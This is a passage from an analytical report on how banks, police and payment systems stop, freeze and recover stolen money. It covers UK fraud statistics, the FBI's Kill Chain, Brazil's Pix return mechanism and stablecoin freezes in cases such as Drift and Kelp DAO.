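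The value of fraud prevented is harder to check than the value lost. A customer who loses £500 will usually complain, and the bank can confirm that the money is missing. When a bank refuses a payment, there may be no complaint, and the bank has to judge whether the payment was fraudulent. Repeated attempts can also inflate the total. If a thief tries to spend £500 on a stolen card five times and succeeds on the sixth, a bank that counts every attempt will report £2,500 prevented and £500 lost, although the thief may have wanted only £500. UK Finance uses agreed definitions and checks its members' submissions for plausibility, but its report doesn't explain how members count repeated attempts.

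Stopping a payment at one bank may also shift the loss to another. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), a conference abstract describing work by the data firm Jaywing, asserts that criminals move to smaller banks and payment firms when one institution tightens its checks. The claim is plausible, but the abstract doesn't measure the pattern. If criminals do this often, the combined total overstates how much crime the checks prevented.

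UK Finance also warns that it revises its figures when it receives corrections or more information, so small changes from one year to the next prove very little. TechRound, a British technology news site, reported from the 2025 edition that banks had prevented £1.45 billion of fraud in 2024, but the tables in the 2026 edition add up to about £1.51 billion for that year. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* also used the 2025 edition and reported a 20% fall in authorised fraud cases in 2024, but the 2026 edition shows them almost unchanged.

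Britain's reimbursement rules also changed on 7 October 2024. Payment firms must now refund many victims of authorised fraud, for payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules cover. The rules give firms more reason to stop fraudulent payments and victims more reason to report them, so recorded losses could rise even if the number of scams did not.

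UK Finance's broader data, which includes international payments and businesses of all sizes, shows that victims got back 61% of authorised fraud losses in 2025, up from 56% in 2024. Much of that money probably came from the banks rather than from the criminals' accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), which introduced the reimbursement rules, cautions that comparisons between its data and UK Finance's figures for 2024 are only indicative.

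The rules don't cover international payments, and scam victims made 12,312 of these in 2025, roughly double the number in 2024. Criminals may have started asking for payment to foreign accounts because British banks were checking domestic transfers more carefully. But the value of these international payments had already risen sharply in 2024, when the rules applied for less than three months.

Scams can also go undetected for years. UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, so some of the investment and romance scams in the 2025 total began before either the refund rules or the longer hold existed.

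### Delays for honest customers

Payment checks mostly inconvenience honest people. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts from many banks' monitoring systems are false. But even when most alerts are false, a system may flag only a small share of honest payments. In the illustration above, more than 98% of the alerts at the middle threshold are false, yet only 1 honest payment in 200 is flagged. Someone who makes 40 payments a month would have one wrongly flagged about every five months.

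How much this matters depends on whether the bank then shows a warning or holds the payment. A warning takes a few seconds to read, but a four-day hold could make somebody miss the completion date on a house. The bank must cover interest and charges that the delay causes directly, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

When the FCA consulted on its guidance, some firms pointed out that if a payment is delayed, an online shop may assume that the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, only for the money to arrive days later. Some firms asked the FCA to exempt payments that customers start through another company's app, but it said that was outside the scope of its guidance.

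These drawbacks are a good reason to keep holds short and rare, but a weak argument against checking payments at all. Hertha's operator could keep false alerts down to 5% by flagging very few accounts, and a bank could reserve holds for the payments with the highest scores and use warnings for the rest. An employee can also release many payments after one phone call. Staff in British bank branches can talk to customers and alert the police through a scheme that, by UK Finance's count, led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million of theft in 2025. But victims of authorised fraud made only about 1% of their payments in branches, so most of them never spoke to an employee before paying.

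UK Finance reports the value of fraud prevented to the nearest £100,000 but publishes no total for legitimate payments that its members delayed or refused. Better evidence on these false alarms should be possible, because the FCA expects firms to record how long they delay each payment and whether they complete it.

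## Recalling and freezing bank transfers after they settle

After a transfer settles, the victim's bank can only ask for the money back, and this works only if the receiving bank freezes the money before it leaves the account. In 2025 the FBI and the banks it contacted froze $679 million, or 58% of the money they pursued. But they pursued only a small fraction of what people reported losing to online crime that year.

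### How the Kill Chain works

The FBI's procedure, the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, depends on the victim, who should ask their own bank to recall the payment as soon as they notice the fraud. They should also ask for a letter of indemnity, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. This letter promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if it returns the money and the fraud claim turns out to be wrong. Without it, the receiving bank may hesitate to take money from its own customer because of a claim by someone it doesn't know.

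The victim then files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, giving the details of both accounts. The center's Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in 2018, checks whether the case meets its criteria. If it does, the team sends the transaction details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. Once the bank replies, the team informs the FBI field office that covers the case. The team can make this request without waiting for a court order, but it needs the bank to cooperate.

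Having the right contact at the receiving bank can help. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal who had impersonated their lawyers by email. The buyers told their own bank, and the lawyers separately tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asked, the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The bank may have placed the hold before the FBI contacted it, but apparently nobody had told the buyers.

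If the money has already moved on, the team can ask the next bank to freeze it too, which the FBI calls pursuing a "second hop". Somebody first has to say where the money went, and often only the first receiving bank knows. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team got the account frozen and learned that other victims had also paid into it. The account's owner turned out to be the victim of a different scam, and the scammers had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The team then started the international version of the procedure. (Its record of that account helped stop a $6 million theft from a city in Oregon a month later.)

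The procedure would probably have been too late to recover the $40,000 in the student's account. If the company noticed the theft on Tuesday morning, the FBI's request would arrive after the account had been emptied on Monday. The student's bank could still name the four other mule accounts, but those were empty too.

### When the money goes abroad

The FBI can't ask every foreign bank for a freeze, so for accounts abroad it works with its overseas offices and FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. The victim or the victim's bank complains to law enforcement, which reviews the complaint and refers it to FinCEN. FinCEN then contacts the FIU in the country that received the money. Victims can't start the process by contacting FinCEN directly.

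FinCEN has no authority over foreign banks either. FinCEN (2026) describes its role as sharing intelligence and encouraging foreign authorities to stop the payment under their own laws. How quickly anyone can freeze the account therefore depends on the receiving country, and some FIUs have no power to suspend a payment.

Since it began in 2015, the program has helped interdict $1.8 billion and recover over $1 billion for 5,790 victims, an average of about $310,000 interdicted per victim. It has dealt with 96 foreign jurisdictions. Business email compromise accounted for $120.5 million of the $268.2 million interdicted between January 2025 and April 2026. In this fraud, a criminal breaks into or imitates a business email account and persuades someone to send a payment to the wrong place.

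It is easy to mistake interdicted money for recovered money. FinCEN counts $157.3 million as recovered since January 2025, which is 59% of the amount interdicted in the same period, although some of it may come from earlier freezes. In 2022, FinCEN announced that the program had already aided in "recovering" more than $1.1 billion. That figure probably included money that foreign banks had frozen but not returned. If all of it had gone back to victims, the total recovered should now be well above $1.2 billion, and FinCEN would probably report that total.

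### The 2025 results and what they leave out

The Recovery Asset Team started the Kill Chain for 3,900 incidents in 2025, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.164 billion that thieves had tried to take. They froze 61% of the $833 million in the 3,574 domestic cases. The totals imply that they froze about 52% of the $331 million in the 326 international cases.

The FBI's annual reports for the two previous years give higher rates.

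| Year | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,008 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| 2024 | 3,020 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The amount frozen rose each year, but the amount that thieves tried to take rose faster. Between 2024 and 2025, attempted theft in these cases grew by about $316 million and frozen money by about $117 million, so banks froze 37 cents for each additional dollar of attempted theft. Thieves may be emptying accounts sooner, or the change in the types of cases may explain the gap. Most cases used to involve business email compromise, but in 2025 the team handled more tech-support scams and account takeovers, in which a thief gains control of the victim's bank account. These totals aren't detailed enough to separate the two explanations.

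Account takeovers are harder to pursue because the thief can split the money before it leaves the victim's bank. The FBI warns that one incident can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. If an employee needed ten minutes to prepare each freeze request, 50 requests would take more than eight hours. Software could shorten this, but the receiving banks would still have 50 accounts to check. The average account takeover loss was about $77,000, so splitting it 50 ways would leave only about $1,500 to recover from each account.

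These transfers go through ACH, the American system for batched bank payments, so a victim who notices quickly may have several hours to stop them. If the thief used instant payments for the same 50 transfers, the victim would not have those hours.

The 58% rate applies only to cases that entered the Kill Chain. Of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the complaint center in 2025, about 5.6% entered the Kill Chain and banks froze 3.3%. Fewer than 4 in 1,000 complaints entered it. The average Kill Chain case involved almost $300,000, compared with about $20,700 for all complaints.

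One reason is that $11.4 billion of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, much of which a bank could never have frozen. Leaving out those losses raises the share frozen to about 7%. The adjustment is rough because some victims of cryptocurrency fraud start with a bank transfer, and some of the remaining losses were paid by card or in cash.

The process also works better for victims who notice early and know which account received the money. Someone who has paid a fake investment adviser for six months may report the fraud the day they discover it and still be months late for most of the payments. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses, but less than 1% of that entered the Kill Chain, and banks froze only half of what did. If the FBI extended the process to every complaint, the success rate would almost certainly fall, although the total amount frozen would probably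 rise.

Victims may wait a long time to get back money that a bank has frozen. When several victims have paid into one account, as in the Missouri case, someone must decide how much belongs to each. If the account holder claims the money, the government may have to go to court. The FBI publishes no figure for how much of the $679 million went back to victims. If international cases followed FinCEN's rate of 59%, victims would get back about 30% of the money in those cases.

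### How many hours a victim has

FinCEN says it is most likely to intercept or recover money when somebody reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours. It doesn't give recovery rates for different delays, so it is unclear whether the chance of recovery falls sharply during those 72 hours or barely changes.

Some money stays in place for longer. In July 2024, a commodity firm in Singapore received an email, apparently from a supplier, asking for payment to a new account in Timor-Leste. The firm sent $42.3 million on 19 July and discovered the fraud four days later. On 25 July, the authorities confirmed that they had withheld $39 million, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024). More than 90% of the money was still recoverable six days after the payment.

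This is hard to reconcile with the Indian banker's estimate that banks have a minute or so to catch a fraudulent payment, unless the two kinds of theft work differently. A thief who has impersonated a supplier has little reason to hurry, because he expects the victim to notice nothing until the real supplier asks for its money. Moving $40 million out of a new account in an afternoon could also make its bank suspicious. A thief passing a few thousand dollars through a mule account has more reason to hurry, and would have less to explain to the bank.

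The 72-hour advice probably reflects the habits of people who steal by email and wire transfer. It may offer little protection against a thief who plans to empty the receiving account immediately. The published cases are also a poor sample, because police rarely publicize cases in which the account was already empty.

### INTERPOL's stop-payment requests

The Timor-Leste case used Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), which INTERPOL launched in 2022. It lets police in the victim's country directly ask police in the receiving country to stop a payment. As with FinCEN's program, the receiving country has to act under its own laws.

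Some victims have recovered all their money through I-GRIP. A South Korean steel company sent $3.91 million to an account in Dubai, then noticed that somebody had forged its shipping documents. Korean and Emirati police used I-GRIP to intercept the money, and the company got all of it back, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* (2025). In the police operation that launched the system, British and Irish police recovered about €1.2 million lost to email scams, according to INTERPOL's *Cyber-enabled financial crime*.

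The success rate of these requests is unclear. Countries had intercepted more than $200 million through I-GRIP by 2023, according to INTERPOL, but this total doesn't include the money they tried and failed to stop. An INTERPOL officer at a banking conference was unable to release statistics on the system's use, according to Finextra's *Sibos*.

INTERPOL reports larger totals for its police operations, but these don't measure how much I-GRIP stops on its own. In an operation that ran from January to April 2026, police in 97 countries and territories intercepted $293 million and blocked 31,014 bank accounts, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). I-GRIP was one of several methods they used, and the announcement links only one amount to it, a $6.6 million transfer that Singapore and Oman blocked after criminals impersonated a trading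 firm's supplier.

### India's helpline

Victims of online fraud in India can call a national helpline, 1930, or complain through a government website. The complaint enters a system that connects police with banks, so the victim doesn't need to find the right person at the receiving bank. The bank that has the money then puts a hold on it. The government created the system so that victims could report fraud immediately and fraudsters could be stopped from siphoning off the money, according to a reply to parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

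*Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (Sharma, 2026) reports Indian fraud losses of 225 billion rupees for 2025 and 82 billion rupees "saved". The 82 billion appears to be a running total that includes earlier years, so dividing it by the 2025 losses, which gives 36%, probably overstates the share that India stopped that year. The total had reached about 112 billion rupees by the end of June 2026, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026).

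The difference, just under 30 billion rupees, matches the amount that Ease My Prep, a study site for civil service candidates, says banks have recently put on hold. The site puts this at about 29% of the money lost. It is a weak source, but the match with the two official totals makes that figure more credible.

Returning money to victims has been much harder than freezing it. Ease My Prep's summary also reports that from 2021 to May 2026, victims lost 644 billion rupees, banks froze 107 billion, and victims got back only 3.2 billion, or 3% of the frozen money and 0.5% of the losses. Victims have generally needed a court order to get a refund, which probably explains much of the gap. If the refund figure is right, most of the money described as "saved" was kept from thieves but had not been returned to victims.

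According to the same summary, the helpline sent only about 286,000 of 1.27 million complaints to banks for action. Some of the others may have arrived too late or involved no bank transfer.

### Brazil's return mechanism

Brazil has built recalls into Pix. Since October 2025, customers have been able to dispute a payment with a button in their banking app. The customer's bank then notifies the receiving bank, which must block the money before it investigates. The receiving bank has up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. If it finds fraud, the customer's bank has 72 hours to request the return.

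Banks therefore block the money before they investigate, but until recently this worked poorly. They recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed money in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The central bank attributes this to thieves quickly spreading the money over several accounts, while the mechanism could reach only the first.

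A new version follows the money further. Central bank software starts with the disputed payment and looks for later transfers that probably carried the same money. It can consider the size of each transfer, how long money stayed in an account, and the number of steps from the victim. An algorithm then selects the most promising transfers and sends notices to all the banks involved.

In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000. The first account is empty when the notice arrives, but banks have blocked 200 in one mule account, 50 in another and 800 in a third. The victim recovers the full loss from the 200, the 50 and 750 of the 800.

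Real cases will seldom go this smoothly. The mechanism can return money only along an unbroken chain of accounts whose banks have all confirmed fraud. If a bank in the middle rejects its notice, money that has already moved past that bank stays where it is. An honest shopkeeper who has sold goods to the thief also keeps the payment, so money becomes much harder to recover once somebody has spent it.

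The new version became compulsory on 2 February 2026, but at first it covered only the original payment. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) scheduled the deeper tracing for 11 May. The 9.3% figure therefore describes the old mechanism, and it is too early to know how much the new one will improve on it.

A receiving bank can also act without a complaint. If it suspects an incoming Pix payment is fraudulent, it can block the money for up to 72 hours while it checks, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). Until September 2025, this power covered only individuals' accounts, so criminals who could obtain a business account had a reason to use one.

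### Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre

Singapore's police run an Anti-Scam Centre that works directly with banks and can freeze accounts. In May and June 2026, the centre and five banks looked for scams in progress using software that automates routine office tasks. They disrupted more than 600 scam attempts and averted potential losses of more than S$38 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

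The S$38 million is an estimate of what victims might have lost and presumably includes money they had not yet sent, so it can't be compared directly with frozen money. Still, reaching a victim between payments may be the most useful thing the centre does, because victims make the transfer themselves in about 81% of Singapore's reported scams and may be about to make another.

In the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), transferred money counts as "recovered" once the police have frozen it in an account or cryptocurrency wallet, which, according to a footnote, does not mean it has been returned to victims. The police froze S$56.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to an unofficial summary, scam.sg's *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). Losses for that half-year now stand at S$500.2 million, according to Bernama's *Singapore Scam,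 Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026), so the police froze about 11% of the money lost.

### Comparing the results

The FBI's 58% can't be compared directly with Brazil's 9.3%, because the FBI's rate covers large cases that its team chose to pursue, while Brazil's covers every disputed payment. The table instead uses reported losses for every country except Brazil, for which it uses disputed payments.

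| Country | Period | Share frozen | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Kill Chain) | 2025 | 3.3% | No figure |
| Singapore | First half of 2025 | About 11% | No figure |
| India | First half of 2026 | About 29% | 0.5% (2021 to May 2026) |
| Brazil | 2025 | No figure | 9.3% |

India freezes the largest share, but Brazil returns far more than India does. The American figure looks worst partly because it includes so much cryptocurrency fraud and because banks often recall payments for their customers without involving the FBI. Differences in what victims choose to report could also change these figures a lot.

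Freezing a high share of the stolen money is useful even when refunds are slow, because it stops the thief from spending that money. Victims will reasonably care more about the last column.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In an older example, the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, banks stopped most of the money, partly by luck. On the night of Thursday 4 February, hackers used the bank's connection to the SWIFT messaging network to send 35 payment orders, totalling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves.

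The New York Fed carried out five of the 35 orders, sending $101 million, and did not pay the other 30. Several orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and employees looked more closely because "Jupiter" coincidentally matched the name of a shipping company under sanctions.

Of the $101 million, $20 million was on its way to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled "foundation", and a bank on the route asked for clarification. That money went back to Bangladesh.

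The remaining $81 million reached accounts in Manila opened months earlier under false names. Bangladesh Bank was closed on Friday for the weekend, and it did not understand the theft and send requests to stop the payments until Monday 8 February, a public holiday in the Philippines. The Manila branch still let most of the money leave on Tuesday. Much of it went to casinos, and about $15 million was later recovered.

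The money in Manila stayed in the banking system for four days, long enough for a freeze. But Bangladesh Bank had no quick way to reach anyone who could order one, and the branch didn't act on the messages it received. A faster payment system would have made little difference.

### What the successful cases share

Almost every recovery described here began with a victim who knew that money was missing and could name the account that received it. The victim's complaint identifies one payment among millions, which is hard to do with monitoring software, and gives the receiving bank a reason to act. It can also arrive weeks before a suspicious activity report.

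The complaint then has to reach someone who can freeze the account. The FBI keeps a list of contacts at banks, while India and Brazil send notices through a shared system. Bangladesh Bank had to rely on ordinary messages over a holiday weekend. Brazil's approach is probably the easiest to speed up, because the notice can go to several banks at once without anyone looking up a phone number.

The receiving bank must also be willing to hold the money before anyone has proved a crime, because waiting for proof would nearly always make it too late. Brazil's rules require banks to block the money before there is proof, and a letter of indemnity gives an American bank some protection if it does the same.

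This power can harm honest people, because a customer who regrets a purchase can claim it was fraud and tie up the seller's money for days. Banco Central do Brasil has asked banks how to prevent misuse of the dispute button. Its seven-day deadline for investigations at least limits how long an innocent account holder has to wait.

These schemes are much less useful when nobody complains. If somebody earned the money under a false identity or took it from an account its owner rarely checks, there may be no complaint until long after the money has gone. Brazil's 72-hour block is a partial exception because the receiving bank can use it on its own suspicion, but the bank still has to notice something wrong with the payment.

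## Freezing cryptocurrency

Whether anyone can freeze stolen cryptocurrency depends on which token the thief holds and where. In April 2026, hackers who had robbed the trading platform Drift held freezable stablecoins for one to three hours, but the issuer had no legal order and did not freeze them. Later that month, the council that oversees the Arbitrum network secured about $71 million from another theft two days after it happened.

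### Who can block a transfer

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to a blocked list in the contract. Any transfer from that address then fails, even one signed with the right key. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the total frozen at over $4 billion of USDT and over $1 billion of USDC.

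Some issuers can also destroy frozen tokens and create replacements for the victim. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that the issuer of the pxETH token did this with about $2.4 million after a theft from the investment service Yearn in November 2025.

An exchange can refuse to let a customer withdraw stolen coins. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the standard way to recover stolen cryptocurrency, in which investigators trace the coins and intercept them when they reach an exchange or another firm that holds coins for customers. However, the thief decides whether and when to deposit them.

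Validators, the operators who approve a network's transactions, can refuse those from a particular address. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Validators blocked two addresses that held $162 million of it, and a vote with 90.9% support then authorised a software change to recover the money.

Many trading and lending programs have their own emergency pause. A pause keeps the remaining money inside but does not affect money that has already left. The developers of Balancer, a trading service, had let the pause expire in some older pools of money to reassure users that nobody could interfere. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the team could pause only the newer pools.

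Ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer that could freeze it. Unless an exchange holds the coins, stopping a thief from spending them would mean changing the network itself. Ethereum's users did this once, in 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Some users refused the change, and the network split in two. Travers Smith considers a similar change to Bitcoin technically possible but very expensive and very harmful socially.

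Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 had working freeze functions and another 19 could add them with minor changes. VeChain, one of the networks Bybit listed, objected that its blocklist came from a community vote and that no single administrator controls it.

### Delays inside a freeze

Blocking an address takes only seconds or minutes once the issuer has sent the instruction to the network. Before that, somebody has to notice the theft, trace the money to its current address and ask the issuer to block it. The issuer then has to check the request and get the people who control the contract to sign the instruction. If the thief moves the tokens in the meantime, investigators have to find the new address and may have to ask again.

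*Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report*, by AMLBot, which sells tracing software, examines the last part of this delay. It found that over $78 million in USDT moved after a freeze was initiated but before it took effect, a gap that lasted 44 minutes in one example. That is about 2% of the $4 billion that Tether has frozen, if the two figures cover similar periods. More money probably escapes earlier, while investigators are still tracing it or the police are preparing a request.

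Elem and Talmon timed 52 interventions, including freezes and pauses. The last column appears to show the share of money saved in each case, averaged across cases.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the problem | Average share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a fixed set of keys, such as an issuer or a development team | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
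| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The slowest method has the best results mainly because it was used in the easiest cases. In the Sui case, for example, validators had blocked the addresses before the vote, so the money could no longer move. The 88% is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from only five cases.

The times in the table start from the first credible alert, not from the theft. In March 2022, nobody noticed the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge for six days, so even a response 30 minutes after the alert would have come six days after the theft. The 52 cases also leave out victims who got no help. Elem and Talmon identified 601 technical attacks in which an emergency mechanism could in theory have applied, but found that one was used in only 130.

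Even a prompt freeze can fail. In November 2025, Sonic Labs, which develops the Sonic network, froze a thief's suspected addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers from those addresses, but a second address could still move the tokens with the thief's permission, and 78.5% of the money escaped.

### Kelp DAO

On 18 April 2026, attackers got a bridge belonging to Kelp DAO, an Ethereum investment service, to release unbacked tokens nominally worth about $292 million. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in real assets, then moved 30,766 ether of the proceeds, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

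Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's core software immediately. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council took the ether without the attackers' key. The council temporarily altered the contract that carries instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum, which let it send an instruction as if it came from the attackers' address. The instruction moved the ether to a new address, which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governing community can unlock. The council restored the original contract in the same transaction.

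The council's statement dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, which must be a mistake. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours earlier, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as 20 April. The freeze therefore came about two days after the theft.

The change took one transaction, so most of the two days went to preparation and discussion. Law enforcement supplied information about the attackers' identity, and a council member described "countless hours of debates" about whether to act. The council had that long only because the attackers left the ether on Arbitrum. After the freeze, the attackers began moving other money from Ethereum to Bitcoin, according to the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, cited by The Defiant.

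The council secured about 30% of what the attackers had borrowed, but the victims were not the only people claiming it. In May, Arbitrum's community voted to send the ether to a relief fund, with 90.96% in favor, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran had served a notice restraining the transfer. They argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, it was now North Korean property and their clients could claim it. A court later allowed the transfer to Aave, one of the lending services involved in the relief effort. But it did not decide whether the creditors could still claim the money, as The Defiant reported.

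### Drift

According to Fortune (2026), thieves posing as a trading firm approached the team of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, at a conference in late 2025 and gradually won enough trust to gain access to its systems. On 1 April 2026, they withdrew about $285 million in 12 minutes.

The thieves converted the stolen assets to USDC and used Circle's own transfer service to move tens of millions of dollars to Ethereum over several hours during the American working day. A security researcher quoted by Unchained found that they held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it. According to The Defiant, they swapped it for ether and sent that through the mixer Tornado Cash, where Circle could no longer freeze the funds.

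Circle was technically able to block those wallets. But its *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) states that the company freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it. To save the money under that policy, someone would have had to trace it, persuade an authority to act and deliver the order to Circle within about three hours.

A company willing to act on its own judgement might have frozen the funds in that time, since key holders in Elem and Talmon's sample typically needed about half an hour after an alert. But thieves who expected a freeze might have avoided USDC and swapped directly into ether. A Drift user argues in a lawsuit that Circle's inaction in earlier cases may have encouraged hackers who would otherwise avoid freezable assets, according to DL News. If so, a stricter freezing policy would have saved less than the amount of USDC that passed through Circle's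 system.

Tether later committed up to $127.5 million to help Drift's customers. Sypalo and Syrotin contrast this with Circle's refusal, but this commitment did not freeze the stolen money. According to Travers Smith, customers receive tokens that represent a claim on a recovery pool linked to revenue. The plan may repay some of their losses, but it leaves the stolen money with the thieves.

### THORChain

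THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, can stop trading automatically. Each of its operators' computers, called nodes, compares the amount a shared vault should hold with the amount actually there. If more than 66% of the nodes find a shortfall of over 1% on the same blockchain, trading there stops.

On 15 May 2026, an attacker took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's five vaults. According to THORChain (2026), automatic halts began within minutes and covered six blockchains after about 52 minutes. Each operator can also pause trading for about an hour, and 18 to 20 of them combined their pauses. Three votes are enough for a longer halt. The whole network had stopped within about two hours of the first human alarm.

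In its second report on the $10.7 million theft, THORChain (2026) acknowledges that its automatic defences didn't stop the attack, because the attacker already had the vault's full key and moved the assets before any halt could take effect. The other four vaults escaped mainly because the attacker would have had to repeat the preparation for each one and put up more capital.

Sypalo and Syrotin present the halt as a form of protection and note that individual users lost nothing, but that was only because the network's own funds covered the loss. THORChain is now adding closer monitoring of its validators, which might reveal an attack while it is being prepared. It is also considering letting new validators secure only smaller vaults at first.

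### How much victims recover

By Sypalo and Syrotin's count, victims recovered 4.6% of the stolen value in the first half of 2025 and 10.86% in the first half of 2026. The share of thefts with any recovery rose less, from 4.2% (5 of 119) to 7.1% (16 of 224). With so few recoveries, that increase could easily be due to chance.

Sypalo and Syrotin think the faster disclosure of thefts in 2026 helped, but acknowledge that their data do not show it caused the improvement. Recovery also depends on whether anyone can freeze the stolen asset and whether the thief will negotiate.

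The $71 million frozen on Arbitrum may explain most of the increase. Recoveries in early 2026 came to about $143 million, and Sypalo and Syrotin do not say whether that total includes the Arbitrum money. If it does, the recovery rate without that case would be about 5.5%, not much higher than the year before. Early disclosure may have helped the council, but the council's power to take the ether mattered more.

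Other recoveries came from negotiation. The thieves who robbed Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance returned most of the money after each victim let them keep about 10%. Publicity may have put pressure on them, but a thief can accept such an offer long after the theft. The half-yearly averages cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Researchers would need to compare thefts of similar sizes and assets that were disclosed quickly with those disclosed slowly.

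### The law on freezing and self-held wallets

According to Juvinski and colleagues, the GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of 2025, imposes comprehensive anti-money-laundering requirements on issuers. In April 2026 the Treasury was still writing rules under the Act, including rules on preventing financial crime. Circle argued at the time that the tools for faster intervention already existed but the legal framework to authorise it was not yet complete.

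Circle wants a safe harbour for issuers that freeze money quickly, which Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* describes as a carve-out from liability. Without one, an issuer that freezes the wrong wallet might have to compensate the wallet's owner, while an issuer that waits for an order has a clearer defence.

The Drift lawsuit could create the opposite incentive. The plaintiffs want a court to find that an issuer able to freeze tokens must do so in real time. Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* predicts that the case will be hard to win and quotes a reporter who notes that no traditional bank has such an obligation.

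Self-held wallets raise a different problem because their owners keep the secret keys themselves and no company holds the coins. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed that banks and money services businesses verify identities and report transactions with such wallets above $10,000. Related transactions within 24 hours would have counted together, and the businesses would also have had to keep records of transactions above $3,000. A second proposal in October 2023 would have required reports on international transactions involving mixers, including customers' wallet and internet addresses.

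FinCEN withdrew both proposals on 5 October 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The agency accepted concerns that the mixer rule defined mixing so broadly that it could discourage legitimate activity and create a large reporting burden. The definition covered single-use wallets and swaps between currencies, which many people use for ordinary reasons. A presidential working group had also pointed out that people can use mixers lawfully to protect their financial privacy.

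Neither rule took effect, so firms have the same duties as before, including filing suspicious activity reports. The proposals wouldn't have let anyone freeze a self-held wallet. They would mainly have helped investigators trace funds afterward, because the reports would have included names and addresses that do not appear on a blockchain.

### Freezing without a court order

Tether is more willing than Circle to freeze funds without a court order. According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, Tether grants some police requests without one and says it has helped freeze about $4.7 billion linked to illicit activity. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ about more than a dozen troubled cases involving Circle, including some in which it declined police requests to freeze victims' money.

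ZachXBT has listed 15 hacks in which he believes Circle did too little. Gizmodo puts the combined losses in the incidents he criticised at over $420 million. Circle could not have saved all of it, since some of the money was probably never in USDC or had left before anyone raised the alarm. But his basic complaint is reasonable, because a court order that arrives the next morning cannot stop a thief who needs only three hours to move the money.

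Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, sees a "moral quandary" in letting a private company decide whose money to freeze. A company that can freeze funds on its own judgement could block a political opponent, or a customer it has mistaken for a thief. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide for people with frozen Tether tokens (USDT), warns that holders often get little explanation. They may also have little time to object before their tokens are destroyed, as happened to more than half of all frozen USDT in 2025.

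Mistakes would be common if issuers relied on software alone. Juvinski and colleagues labelled about 364,000 of 55 million stablecoin addresses as malicious or suspicious, fewer than 1 in 150. Suppose a program caught 80% of these but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If an issuer froze every flagged address, about 546,000 of them would be innocent and 291,000 would be malicious or suspicious. A victim's report of a particular theft is much better evidence, although investigators can still trace money to the wrong person.

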